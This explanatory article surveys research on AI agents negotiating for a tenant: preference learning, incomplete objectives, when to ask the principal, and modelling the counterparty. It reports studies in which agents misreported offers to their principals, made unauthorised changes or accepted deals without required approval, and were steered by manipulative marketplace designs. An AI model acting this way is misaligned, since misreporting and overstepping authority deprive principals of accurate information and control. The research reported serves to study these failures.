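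One answer is that the agent should aim for what the tenant would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. This works well for the break clause, where the agent should explain the clause and the fee, then go by what the tenant wants afterwards. It also helps with the tenant who becomes lease-focused. Their new weights would be an improvement if the agent had pointed out that their job might end in six months, but not if it had only told them horror stories. The utilities are the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell the difference from them alone.

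*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats informed preferences as only a partial solution. They work when someone changes their mind because they learned something or thought harder. But a tenant may come to love quiet after a year in the countryside, and neither the old preference nor the new one is a mistake. People also adapt to bad conditions. Someone who has only lived in damp flats may stop minding the damp, and it isn't obvious that the agent should act on that indifference.

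Giving people more information may also fail to produce a single answer about what they want. The two students who refused to change their bets did so even after hearing exactly how someone could exploit them. Satisfying the "correct" preference can also make someone unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that served his ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

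Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to treating preferences as the target. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. An agent that knows only that the tenant prefers a 6-month lease will keep bargaining for one, but if it also knows that the tenant might have to move for work, it can see that a longer lease with a break clause would do just as well. They add that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, which a utility function can't represent.

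Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching preferences is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can easily trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, they suggest aiming at the standards of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant would say when it is unsure what someone wants, leave hard choices to them, and let their values change without manipulating them. This describes the aim better than a utility function does, but it doesn't say how to tell explanation from manipulation. They leave such standards for society to work out, and their assistant would still have to learn each person's preferences.

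For a single lease, informed preferences still seem a good target, as long as the agent also follows rules about how it informs the tenant. Checking whether the tenant is satisfied would not be enough because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, an AI can satisfy the preferences people express either by respecting their choices or by shaping what they want. The agent could record the tenant's weights before it explains anything, and give the drawbacks of each option along with the benefits. If the weights shift, it could ask what changed the tenant's mind, since learning that a lease allows them to leave early is a better reason to sign it than hearing the agent make the other option sound awful.

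## What happens when the agent's picture of the person leaves something out?

Even a tenant who knows exactly what they want will leave things out when they brief an agent. The flat negotiation has three issues, but a real lease also covers the deposit, pets, guests, subletting and what happens when the boiler breaks. Few tenants would think to mention all of these, and the agent's utility function in effect gives zero weight to whatever they forget.

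Even a complete list of issues can still leave something out, because issues interact. Having to pay for repairs is a bigger risk over 24 months than over 6, and bigger still in an old building, so a single weight can't represent it accurately. A person's limits also depend on their circumstances. The tenant's reservation value is 0.55 only while the flat across town is available. If somebody else takes that flat, a deal worth 0.5 may become better than walking away.

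Baarslag and colleagues say that modelling a negotiation takes specialist skills that most users lack. A model simple enough for users to understand can lead the agent to misjudge offers. They discuss keeping two models, a detailed one for the agent's own use and a simpler one for talking to the user. They expect experts such as estate agents to supply much of the detail.

### How human agents fill the gaps

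Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) mentions several reasons why contracts are routinely incomplete: people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every case and writing it down takes too much work. Utility functions written for AI agents have gaps for similar reasons.

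Legal scholars point out that people can work with incomplete contracts because law and culture supply implied terms. In many places, for example, landlords are legally responsible for major repairs even if the lease doesn't mention them. Someone who finds flats for a living also knows what a normal lease contains, and would question a strange clause without being told to. An agent's picture of the person includes none of this knowledge if it consists only of three weights and a reservation value.

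Language models are trained on a great deal of text about leases, but they don't always use that information. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. In one, a user wanted to share a colleague's earphones to listen to a podcast, so the agent had to switch the sound to mono to let each person hear everything. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Models often failed because they didn't look for available information. The researchers had excluded tasks that every model passed, so agents probably fail less often on ordinary requests. The models tested are also now old.

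Models also tend to leave gaps in the contracts they write. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had models negotiate catering contracts when prices, spoilage and delivery losses were uncertain. Unless prompted, the models didn't add clauses for things going wrong. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides.

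### Why optimising for some things can sacrifice the rest

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when an incomplete objective does real harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's proxy objective covers only J of them. The person's true utility U(s) rises with every attribute of the state s. Limited resources (the constraint C(s) ≤ 0) force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value. The agent gradually changes the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

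Their first theorem shows that if this process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy further, so the process would not have settled. This can happen without any hostility toward the person, because the agent has no reason to preserve anything that its objective leaves out.

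This need not make the person worse off, because the gains may outweigh the losses. But the second theorem gives two conditions under which every incomplete proxy eventually harms the person, whatever the starting point and whatever method the agent uses. Roughly, the first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. The first tends to hold when people benefit less and less from more of the same thing. The further the omitted attribute can fall, the greater the harm, with no upper limit.

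Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only the first two. The squares of the four scores can total at most 100. Suppose no score can fall below zero, and the site starts with high scores for diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
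|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first, which could convince the designers that the proxy works. True utility then falls well below where it started, while the proxy keeps improving.

Some reviewers questioned how well these results apply to real systems, according to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). A lease can't make the tenant's life worse without limit, so the most extreme result doesn't apply to the flat example, but omitted attributes still suffer there for the same reason. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that even a proxy that covers every attribute can lead to a very bad outcome if it trades them off at the wrong rates. The agent that swapped the tenant's weights on rent and lease made a mild version of this mistake.

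### Remedies that work in theory

One remedy is to stop the agent from changing any attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy values the other attributes correctly, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain difficult for an agent to avoid affecting a large number of things nobody has listed.

Another is to let the person replace the proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals, much as an assistance game lets the agent keep learning what the person wants. This isn't enough by itself. The agent could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person had time to react, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, which means that it sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as it needs to for gains in the proxy.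 The person then builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivity:

sensitivityᵢ = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

This measures how much utility the person gains from a little more of attribute i, relative to the resources that increase uses. If the agent makes only small changes between the person's updates to the proxy, each improvement in the proxy also improves true utility. The person has to know which attributes currently matter most, and the agent must not move too fast or obstruct the updates. Progress can also stop before the world reaches its best state.

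Combining the two remedies removes that last limitation. At each step, the agent trades off only the most and least sensitive attributes and leaves the others unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eventually leads to the best possible state, but it requires everything the two remedies require separately.

### The other side can exploit the gap

In that model, omitted attributes get worse only as a side effect of what the agent pursues, but in a negotiation, the counterparty can gain by making them worse. Suppose the landlord offers the low-rent deal with a clause that makes the tenant pay for repairs. The clause lowers the tenant's utility by 0.3, but the agent's utility function doesn't include repairs, so the agent still scores the deal at 0.8 and accepts it. The tenant's actual utility is 0.5, less than the 0.55 they would get by walking away.

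The tenant would need about 120 a month off the rent to make up for the clause, but the agent would accept it with no reduction. With just 5 a month off, the agent would prefer the deal with the clause to the one without it. The landlord could add a cleaning fee and a larger deposit in the same way. The landlord doesn't have to know how the agent works, because they can try different clauses and keep the ones it doesn't object to.

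Websites already use similar tactics on people. *DECEPTICON* (2025) uses "sneaking" for designs that add costs or commitments without clear consent, such as fees that appear only at checkout. In *SusBench* (2025), hidden information and preselected options worked well on both people and AI agents, while more obvious pressure mostly failed.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents in nine simulated marketplaces, where each request had one best product. Agents from five model families bought it 78.6% of the time in neutral marketplaces, but only 17.3% when the marketplaces used sponsored placement, fees disclosed late and other common tactics to favour other products. In one test, the search results showed the price of a product's basic version, while the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra made a worse purchase in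 35 of 60 attempts, and all 35 were of the product with the delayed price.

The agents also added priorities that users had never expressed. When a request gave two preferences equal importance, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the product that best met the first-mentioned preference, among those it had inspected, in 86 of 100 attempts. Stronger models generally resisted the marketplaces better. Making agents pin down the user's objective before browsing and check their decision before buying also helped, raising Terra's success rate from 11.7% to 66.7% on a subset of the tasks. But these users had stated everything that mattered. The tenant's brief doesn't mention repairs, so checking an offer against it wouldn't reveal a problem with the repairs clause.

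### What should the agent do about an unfamiliar clause?

Suppose the low-rent deal includes a clause that the agent has no weight for. It could be the repairs clause, which lowers the deal's value to the tenant by 0.3, or a harmless rule about where to keep bicycles. The agent treats these as equally likely, and the only alternative to accepting the deal is to walk away.

| Response | Tenant's utility if the clause costs 0.3 | Tenant's utility if it is harmless | Average |
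|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the deal | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Reject the deal | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Ask for the usual terms, and the landlord agrees | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ask the tenant, then decide | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.675 |

Uncertainty about the weights for rent, lease and date doesn't help, because none of them covers repairs. The agent needs a separate allowance for issues nobody mentioned. Even then, it would accept this deal, because 0.65 is more than 0.55. It would walk away only if it thought the chance of a costly clause was above five in six. It should consider that the landlord chose to add the clause, which makes it more likely to benefit the landlord at the tenant's expense. Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to ask about the clause, which it wouldn't have if it assumed the clause cost nothing.

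Rejecting every unusual term saves the tenant 0.05 when the clause is costly and loses them 0.25 when it is harmless. This caution makes more sense when the possible loss is much larger, such as unlimited liability for structural repairs, or when plenty of similar flats are available with ordinary leases.

The agent could instead assume that unmentioned issues are best left at their usual state, and ask the landlord to remove the clause. This is the closest equivalent in a negotiation to holding omitted attributes fixed, and law and custom help define what is usual. The landlord would still get 0.7 from the low-rent deal, twice their reservation value, so they might well agree. But the usual terms don't suit everyone. For example, a standard lease may ban pets, which is a serious problem for a tenant who forgot to mention their cat.

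If the landlord insists on the clause, asking the tenant is better on average than accepting or rejecting it without asking, as long as the tenant loses less than 0.025 to the effort and delay of the question. A sensible agent would therefore usually propose the ordinary terms first and go back to the tenant if the landlord refuses.

### Do agents notice what is missing?

An agent can't do any of this unless it notices that something is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, using four different programs to run them as agents. When the instructions left out constraints or made them ambiguous, the agents completed almost as many tasks as with full instructions, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73 percentage points. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because agents can't follow a rule they have no way of knowing.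 But the researchers estimated that most of the violations would have remained even if the agents' questions had been answered. An agent can carry on without noticing that a constraint is missing, whereas it may get stuck and ask if it doesn't know its goal.

Agents can also do too much when the instructions are clear. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks, such as replying to a client's complaint. Four sent the reply but also commented on a related internal ticket, which nobody had asked them to do. In 4.1% of successful runs on unambiguous tasks, the agent made at least one unauthorised change. When a request was ambiguous, agents acted without asking 38.8% of the time, even though they were instructed to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) similarly found that coding agents often changed the wrong thing when instructions didn't clearly identify the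 target.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also measured the downside of caution. On 115 of the tasks, mostly the riskier ones, three models received an extra instruction to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named.

| Model | Runs with unauthorised changes | Runs that met the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% → 5.2% | 95.7% → 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% → 12.2% | 93.9% → 80.0% |
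| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% → 7.0% | 97.4% → 84.3% |

The agents made far fewer unauthorised changes, but they also left more work undone. Nobody answered their questions in this test, so agents that get answers should finish more of their tasks. While a tenant's agent waits for an answer, the landlord may let the flat to somebody else, a risk the test didn't include.

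## When should an agent stop negotiating and ask?

An agent that asks the tenant all its questions before the negotiation starts doesn't know which deals the landlord will accept, so it may ask about trade-offs that never come up. If it waits, the landlord's offers and refusals show which deals are possible, and many questions become unnecessary. But the agent may run out of time, or lose a good offer while the tenant thinks.

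Suppose the tenant's agent can ask whether rent or the lease matters more. As before, both answers are equally likely at the start, and the tenant answers correctly 90% of the time. Answering reduces the tenant's payoff by 0.02.

| Deals still available | Expected utility without asking | Expected utility after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rent, middle and short-lease | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
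| Low-rent and middle | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Low-rent only | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

In each case, the tenant can also walk away, which has a utility of 0.55. When only the low-rent deal is left, an answer in favour of the lease lowers that deal's expected utility to 0.53, so the agent would walk away instead. That gains the tenant 0.02, but only half the time, so the expected gain from asking is 0.01. Asking would reduce the tenant's utility by more than that, so the agent should accept the deal without asking.

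Delay can also cancel the benefit of asking a better question. Suppose the low-rent and middle deals are available, but there is a one-in-four chance that somebody else takes the flat while the agent waits for an answer. Expected utility after asking falls from 0.71 to 0.67, and accounting for the effort of answering lowers it to 0.65, the same as without asking.

### Which offer to ask about

Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (2015), gave an exact rule for a simplified version of this problem. The agent has a probability distribution over the principal's utility for each possible offer, and can pay a cost c to learn that utility exactly. It also has an estimate of the probability p that the counterparty would accept the offer. If the counterparty refuses, the agent expects to get α from the rest of the negotiation. An offer with utility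 U is therefore worth

v = pU + (1 − p)α

Planning for every possible sequence of answers would take too long. But the problem has the same form as one that Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, in which Pandora pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and can keep only one prize. The solution gives each unopened box, or here each uncertain offer, an index z:

E[max(v − z, 0)] = c

An offer's index, z, is the value of a known option at which the expected gain from asking about the offer would equal the cost of asking. The agent asks about the offer with the highest index if that index is higher than the value of its best known option. Otherwise it stops asking and takes the best known option, which may mean making an offer, accepting one or walking away. The agent only needs to calculate the indices once per round, because an answer about one offer doesn't change the indices of the others.

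In Baarslag and Gerding's example, an agent is buying software for Alice and the negotiation is almost over. Going without the software is worth 0.2 to Alice, and each question the agent asks her lowers the value of the result by 0.2.

| Offer | Alice's utility | Chance the supplier accepts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| Second | Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
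| Third | Anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

The agent asks about the first offer and accepts it if Alice's utility for it is above 0.325. Otherwise it asks about the third offer and proposes it, whatever she says. The first two offers have the same average utility, but asking about the first is more useful because it might turn out to be excellent, and if it turns out to be bad, the agent can still try something else.

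The answer to the question about the third offer can't change what the agent does, but the agent has to ask because the model only lets it propose or accept offers whose utility it knows. This rule guarantees that Alice never gets a deal worse than walking away, but here it leaves the agent with a plan worth about 0.35 on average, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. Proposing the third offer without asking anything would be worth 0.525.

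The rule also assumes that an answer about one offer reveals nothing about the others. This is unrealistic in the flat example, because learning that the tenant cares most about rent changes the expected utility of several deals at once. Baarslag and Gerding acknowledge that asking about weights could work better when utility is additive.

They tested the rule in 200 simulated scenarios, each with ten possible agreements, at costs from 0 to 1 per question. At costs between 0.1 and 0.7, it did significantly better than asking about everything, asking at random, or asking about the offers with the highest expected value after costs. When questions were free, it did as well as asking about everything. Above a cost of about 0.65, the best choice was to ask nothing and walk away. The agents had accurate probabilities for both the principal and the counterparty, which a real agent would have to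 estimate.

### Valuing the rest of the negotiation

Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, let the agent make offers whose utility it doesn't know, and let one answer affect its beliefs about many deals. The agent plans one offer for each remaining round. If the counterparty would accept the k-th offer with probability aₖ, and failing to agree is worth nothing, the plan's expected utility is

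Σₖ aₖ (1 − a₁)…(1 − aₖ₋₁) E[U(xₖ)]

Each term is the chance that the counterparty refuses all the earlier offers and accepts this one, multiplied by the offer's expected utility. The agent builds the plan by repeatedly adding the offer that improves it most, and puts the offers in order of expected utility. Baarslag and Kaisers proved that this finds the best plan. The value of a question is how much the agent expects the answer to improve the plan, so it depends on how likely the counterparty is to agree to anything.

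Suppose the landlord hasn't made an offer yet, and the agent has two rounds in which it can propose the low-rent deal, the short-lease deal or both. If the landlord would certainly accept either, asking the tenant whether rent or the lease matters more is worth 0.12. If the landlord has a 50% chance of accepting each proposal, the question is worth 0.035. At 20%, it is worth only 0.008, so the agent should make its proposals without asking.

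Baarslag and Kaisers tested their method in three standard negotiation scenarios with ten rounds. The agent started out knowing nothing about the principal's utilities and could choose from 258 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain deal had a utility above 0.3. Each question carried a penalty in utility. At every penalty they tried, the agent did better than agents that chose questions to reduce uncertainty as much as possible. It also did significantly better than asking nothing when the penalty per question was less than 6% of the highest achievable utility. The simulated counterparty never made offers, and the agent knew how likely it was to accept each deal, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would choose questions while also learning about the counterparty.

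### Negotiating first and asking afterwards

An agent can also negotiate a provisional deal, then ask the principal to approve or change it. In *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty*, Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues (2022) tried this with 132 students, who could sell access to five kinds of data on their phones, including photos and messages. The students thought the researchers would publish whatever they shared. The agent used Weitzman's rule to decide which combinations of data to request a price for, then showed the student the best result. The student could change any of the five settings and pay a small fee for a new price. From each change, the agent learned that the student preferred one deal to another, and it could use this in the next of eight negotiations.

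Filipczuk and colleagues compared two agents to manual negotiation, which started from random settings, and to fixed offers that students could only accept or decline. One agent learned from each student individually, and the other sorted students into three types by how much they shared.

| Condition | Settings left unchanged | Perceived effort (20-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offers | – | 4.2 |
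| Manual negotiation | 61% | 5.3 |
| Agent learning from the individual | 59% | 5.9 |
| Agent using three types | 65% | 3.6 |

The agent that used types was more accurate overall, though the individual agent improved with practice and overtook it in the seventh negotiation. But neither did much better than random settings. Students left 61% of the random settings unchanged, although a random setting should match their preference only half the time. They apparently accepted some settings just because they were already selected, so a tenant may approve a provisional deal that doesn't suit them.

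Students shared data more than 2.5 times as often when they could negotiate. They regretted about 16% of their decisions to share, with no significant difference between the conditions. The researchers considered this a good result, but students who share much more and regret it at a similar rate also regret more decisions in total.

### Competitions with partly known preferences

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition is a yearly contest between negotiating programs. In 2019, its main league gave each agent a ranking of some of the possible deals instead of its principal's utility function. The organisers then scored the agent's deals with the true function, which was additive. The agents couldn't ask questions, so they had to work out the principal's preferences from the ranking.

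*Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) reports that AgentGG won with an average utility of 0.76, ahead of KakeSoba with 0.74 and SAGA with 0.73. The weakest of the 21 agents scored 0.32. AgentGG estimated its principal's preferences with a frequency-based statistical model. SAGA used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varied candidate estimates and kept those that scored best on rank correlation. winkyAgent, which fitted its estimates by gradient descent, won a separate prize for the highest product of both sides' utilities. The organisers concluded that agents can learn enough about the true utility function from a partial ranking to negotiate well.

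The 2020 league gave agents less information at the start but let them pay to find out where another deal belonged in the ranking. Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021), in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, list the five finalists:

| Agent | Average utility | Cost of questions | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 |
| Hamming agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 |
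| Shine agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 |
| AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 |
| ANGEL party | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |

AgentKT, which Ninagawa and colleagues built, got the best deals but came fourth because it incurred the largest penalty for asking questions. It started with the principal's ideal deal and asked how far that deal would fall in the principal's ranking if each issue in turn changed to its worst option. For the flat, a rent of 1,200 would lower the ideal deal's utility to 0.5, starting on the 15th would lower it to 0.7, and a 24-month lease would lower it to 0.8. From that order, AgentKT would assign weights of 1/2 to rent, 1/3 to the start date and 1/6 to lease length, which are close to this tenant's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But it would assign the same weights to any tenant with the same order of priorities, even one who cared about almost nothing except rent.

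AgentKT then asked about three deals it was planning to offer. It asked the same number of questions however much it had already learned from the initial ranking. The Hamming agent came second without asking any. Ninagawa and colleagues think the initial rankings probably contained enough information, and that an agent should be able to recognise this and ask less. The agents also bargained in different ways, so the results don't show how much any particular question helped.

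### Do language-model agents ask at sensible times?

Agents often don't stop to ask, although much of the evidence comes from tasks other than negotiation. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it later. When the goal was unclear, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks if they got the missing information a tenth of the way through, 50% at three-tenths, and 39% at seven-tenths, which was about the same as never getting it. Information about which data to use stayed helpful for longer.

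In 300 other sessions, three models could ask for the missing information themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average and Claude's came 50% of the way through, much too late to clear up the goal. These models are now old, and the best time to ask may differ in a negotiation, where an agent can learn which deals are available by waiting. But a tenant's agent should probably ask about the reservation value at the start, because it can't undo a lease that turns out to be worse than walking away.

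Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, gave negotiating agents a clear rule about when to ask. They could accept good offers on their own and had to refuse bad ones, but needed the principal's approval for those in between. Asking used only one of ten turns. Even so, 17 open-weight models accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. Liu ran the models with little or no reasoning before they answered, so they might do better with more reasoning.

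Better methods for deciding when to ask already exist. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. On four tasks, including flight booking, this worked at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules. Simply limiting the number of questions can also help. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that limiting customer-service agents to one to three questions reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions.

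Consulting the principal can also improve a deal without teaching the agent anything about the principal's preferences. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. Some agents could consult a simulated principal, while others had only a written description of the principal's preferences.

| Principal's involvement | Change in payout | Runs in which the agent misled or wrongly hurried its principal |
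|---|---|---|
| Throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Only before the negotiation | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Always replied "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |

The agents without a principal to consult already knew the preferences, so better information can't explain the higher payouts. Agents that could consult a principal seem to have bargained harder. They made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9, and usually conceded in smaller steps. Payouts rose most when the two sides haggled over one price or split a sum of money. They didn't rise significantly in two games where the sides divided several kinds of item and could both benefit from good trades. The flat negotiation is more like those two games.

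The most common problem was that agents gave their principals a false or incomplete account of the negotiation, which happened in 13% of runs. For example, an agent might report an offer of $52 when the counterparty had offered $48. Agents misled or wrongly hurried their principals in 1.6% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, the lowest rate, and in 50% with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, the highest. In a further test with four models, that rate fell from 13.4% to 4.3% when agents no longer needed approval for the final deal, so much of the misreporting seems to happen when an agent presents a deal for approval. A tenant should see the landlord's actual offer next to the agent's question, because the tenant's answer is of little use if the agent has described the deal wrongly.

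## How can an agent estimate what the other side wants from its offers?

The tenant's agent can ask the tenant about rent and leases, but the landlord may not answer such questions honestly. The landlord still has to make offers, and the agent can use them to estimate what the landlord wants. A landlord who lowers the rent before shortening the lease probably cares more about the length of the lease than the rent.

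Most research on these clues uses the alternating-offers protocol. One side makes an offer, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer, and so on until one side accepts. If time runs out first, each side gets its reservation value. Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2022) point out in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* that without a deadline, the negotiation might never end, and an agent could make a huge number of proposals just to learn what the other side likes.

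### What is there to estimate?

In their survey, Baarslag and colleagues found that existing methods estimate four things about the counterparty:

| What the agent estimates | How it helps the tenant's agent |
|---|---|
| Preferences | It can find deals that suit the landlord at little loss to the tenant |
| Reservation value, or more generally which offers the counterparty would accept | It can avoid hopeless proposals and needless concessions |
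| Strategy for making offers | It can predict whether waiting will bring a better offer |
| Deadline | It can predict when the landlord will be under pressure to concede |

These are hard to separate, because all of them affect the offers. Many negotiating agents set a target utility for each moment and look for an offer close to it. In a common formula, the target is

u(t) = r + (1 − r)(1 − t^(1/e))

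Here t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, r is the lowest utility the negotiator will go down to, and e controls how early it concedes. For a landlord who will go down to the reservation value of 0.35, the targets are:

| Landlord's strategy | Start | Halfway | 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds out until late (e = 0.2) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Concedes steadily (e = 1) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
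| Concedes early (e = 2) | 1 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Suppose the landlord's offers halfway through are worth 0.68 to the landlord. That fits a landlord who is conceding steadily towards 0.35, but it also fits one who concedes early and will stop at 0.54. The agent also doesn't know the 0.68 figure unless it already knows the landlord's weights.

Researchers usually simplify this problem by assuming some of the answers. Baarslag and colleagues found that every method for estimating a reservation value or deadline had been designed for negotiations over a single issue, such as price, and most assumed the general form of the counterparty's strategy. Estimating either one with several issues and an unknown strategy was still an open problem. To predict the counterparty's next offers, researchers fit a curve if they know roughly what strategy to expect, and otherwise use forecasting methods such as neural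 networks. Prediction is especially hard because the counterparty may change its strategy in response to the agent's offers.

### Estimating a reservation price

In *Bayesian learning in negotiation* (Zeng and Sycara, 1998), agents bargain over price alone and estimate each other's reservation price, the worst price the other side would accept. In the paper's example, a buyer thinks the seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be $100 or $90, and knows that sellers in this business typically ask for 17% more than their lowest price.

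The seller asks for $117. The buyer puts the chance of this at 30% if the seller's limit is $100 and 5% if it is $90. Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.857

The buyer is now 86% sure that the limit is $100, and the average estimate rises from $95 to $98.57.

Zeng and Sycara then ran 500 simulated negotiations in each of three settings. Agents that didn't learn considered only their own limit and conceded 1.5% at a time. The researchers measured joint utility by multiplying the two sides' shares of the gap between their limits. An even split scores 0.25, the maximum, and an 80–20 split scores 0.16.

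| Who learns | Joint utility | Offers exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither side | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 |

The buyer did better when it was the only one learning than when both sides learned. Joint utility fell because the buyer took more of the gap. When two sides bargain only over price, one side's gain is the other's loss, so once a deal is certain, learning can change only how they divide the gap and how long they take. With several issues, learning can also lead them to a deal that is better for both.

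Underestimating the other side's reservation value can do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the tenant's agent knows the landlord's weights and could get a rent of 1,000 for 12 months from the 1st. That deal is worth 0.9 to the tenant and 0.4 to the landlord, just above the landlord's reservation value of 0.35. If the agent estimates the reservation value at 0.5, it will settle for the low-rent deal, which is worth 0.8 to the tenant, a loss of 0.1. If it estimates 0.1, it may hold out for the tenant's ideal contract until the negotiation fails, leaving the tenant with the 0.55 from walking away, a loss of 0.35. Baarslag and colleagues therefore recommend a measure of accuracy that shows whether an estimate is too high or too low.

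### Bayesian estimation of weights

*Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) extends the Bayesian approach to several issues. The method assumes that the counterparty has an additive utility function and gradually concedes. It starts with a list of hypotheses about the counterparty's preferences. Each hypothesis ranks the issues by weight and gives a pattern for how the counterparty values the options on each issue. The values can rise steadily, fall steadily, or peak at one option and fall on either side. For the flat, there are six ways to rank the issues, three patterns each for rent and lease length, and two for the move-in date, which makes 6 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 hypotheses. Unless the agent already knows something about the landlord, it starts by treating all the hypotheses as equally likely.

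To learn from an offer, the agent needs to guess how much it is worth to the landlord. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the counterparty starts with its favourite deal, worth 1, and lowers its target by 0.05 in each round:

u′(t) = 1 − 0.05t

Here t is the round number, starting from 0. The likelihood of an offer b under hypothesis h depends on how close its utility is to that target:

P(b | h) ∝ exp(−(u(b | h) − u′(t))² / (2σ²))

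The spread, σ, represents how far the agent expects offers to stray from the target. The agent then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

To keep the example small, suppose the agent already knows that the landlord wants a high rent, a long lease and a start on the 1st. It considers only two sets of weights on rent, lease and date, both equally likely: (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for a lease-focused landlord and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for a rent-focused one. The landlord opens with 1,200 for 24 months from the 1st. Both kinds of landlord like this deal best, so the agent learns nothing about the weights from it. With the full list of hypotheses, the agent would learn which options the landlord likes best.

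In round 4, when the target is 0.8, the landlord offers 1,000 for 24 months from the 1st. With a spread of 0.2, the update is:

| Landlord | Value of the offer | Distance from target | Likelihood (relative) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease-focused | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 87% |
| Rent-focused | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 13% |

A rent-focused landlord would have had to concede much faster than expected to make this offer, so the landlord is probably lease-focused.

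The size of the update depends heavily on the spread. The probability of a lease-focused landlord would rise above 99.9% with a spread of 0.1, but would reach only 57% with a spread of 0.5. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that too small a spread can lead to wrong conclusions. The update also depends on the weights each hypothesis gives the issues, which they set at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for a ranking of three issues. If the agent used those weights, with the date still last, the offer would raise the probability only to 71%, because the two kinds of landlord would be more alike.

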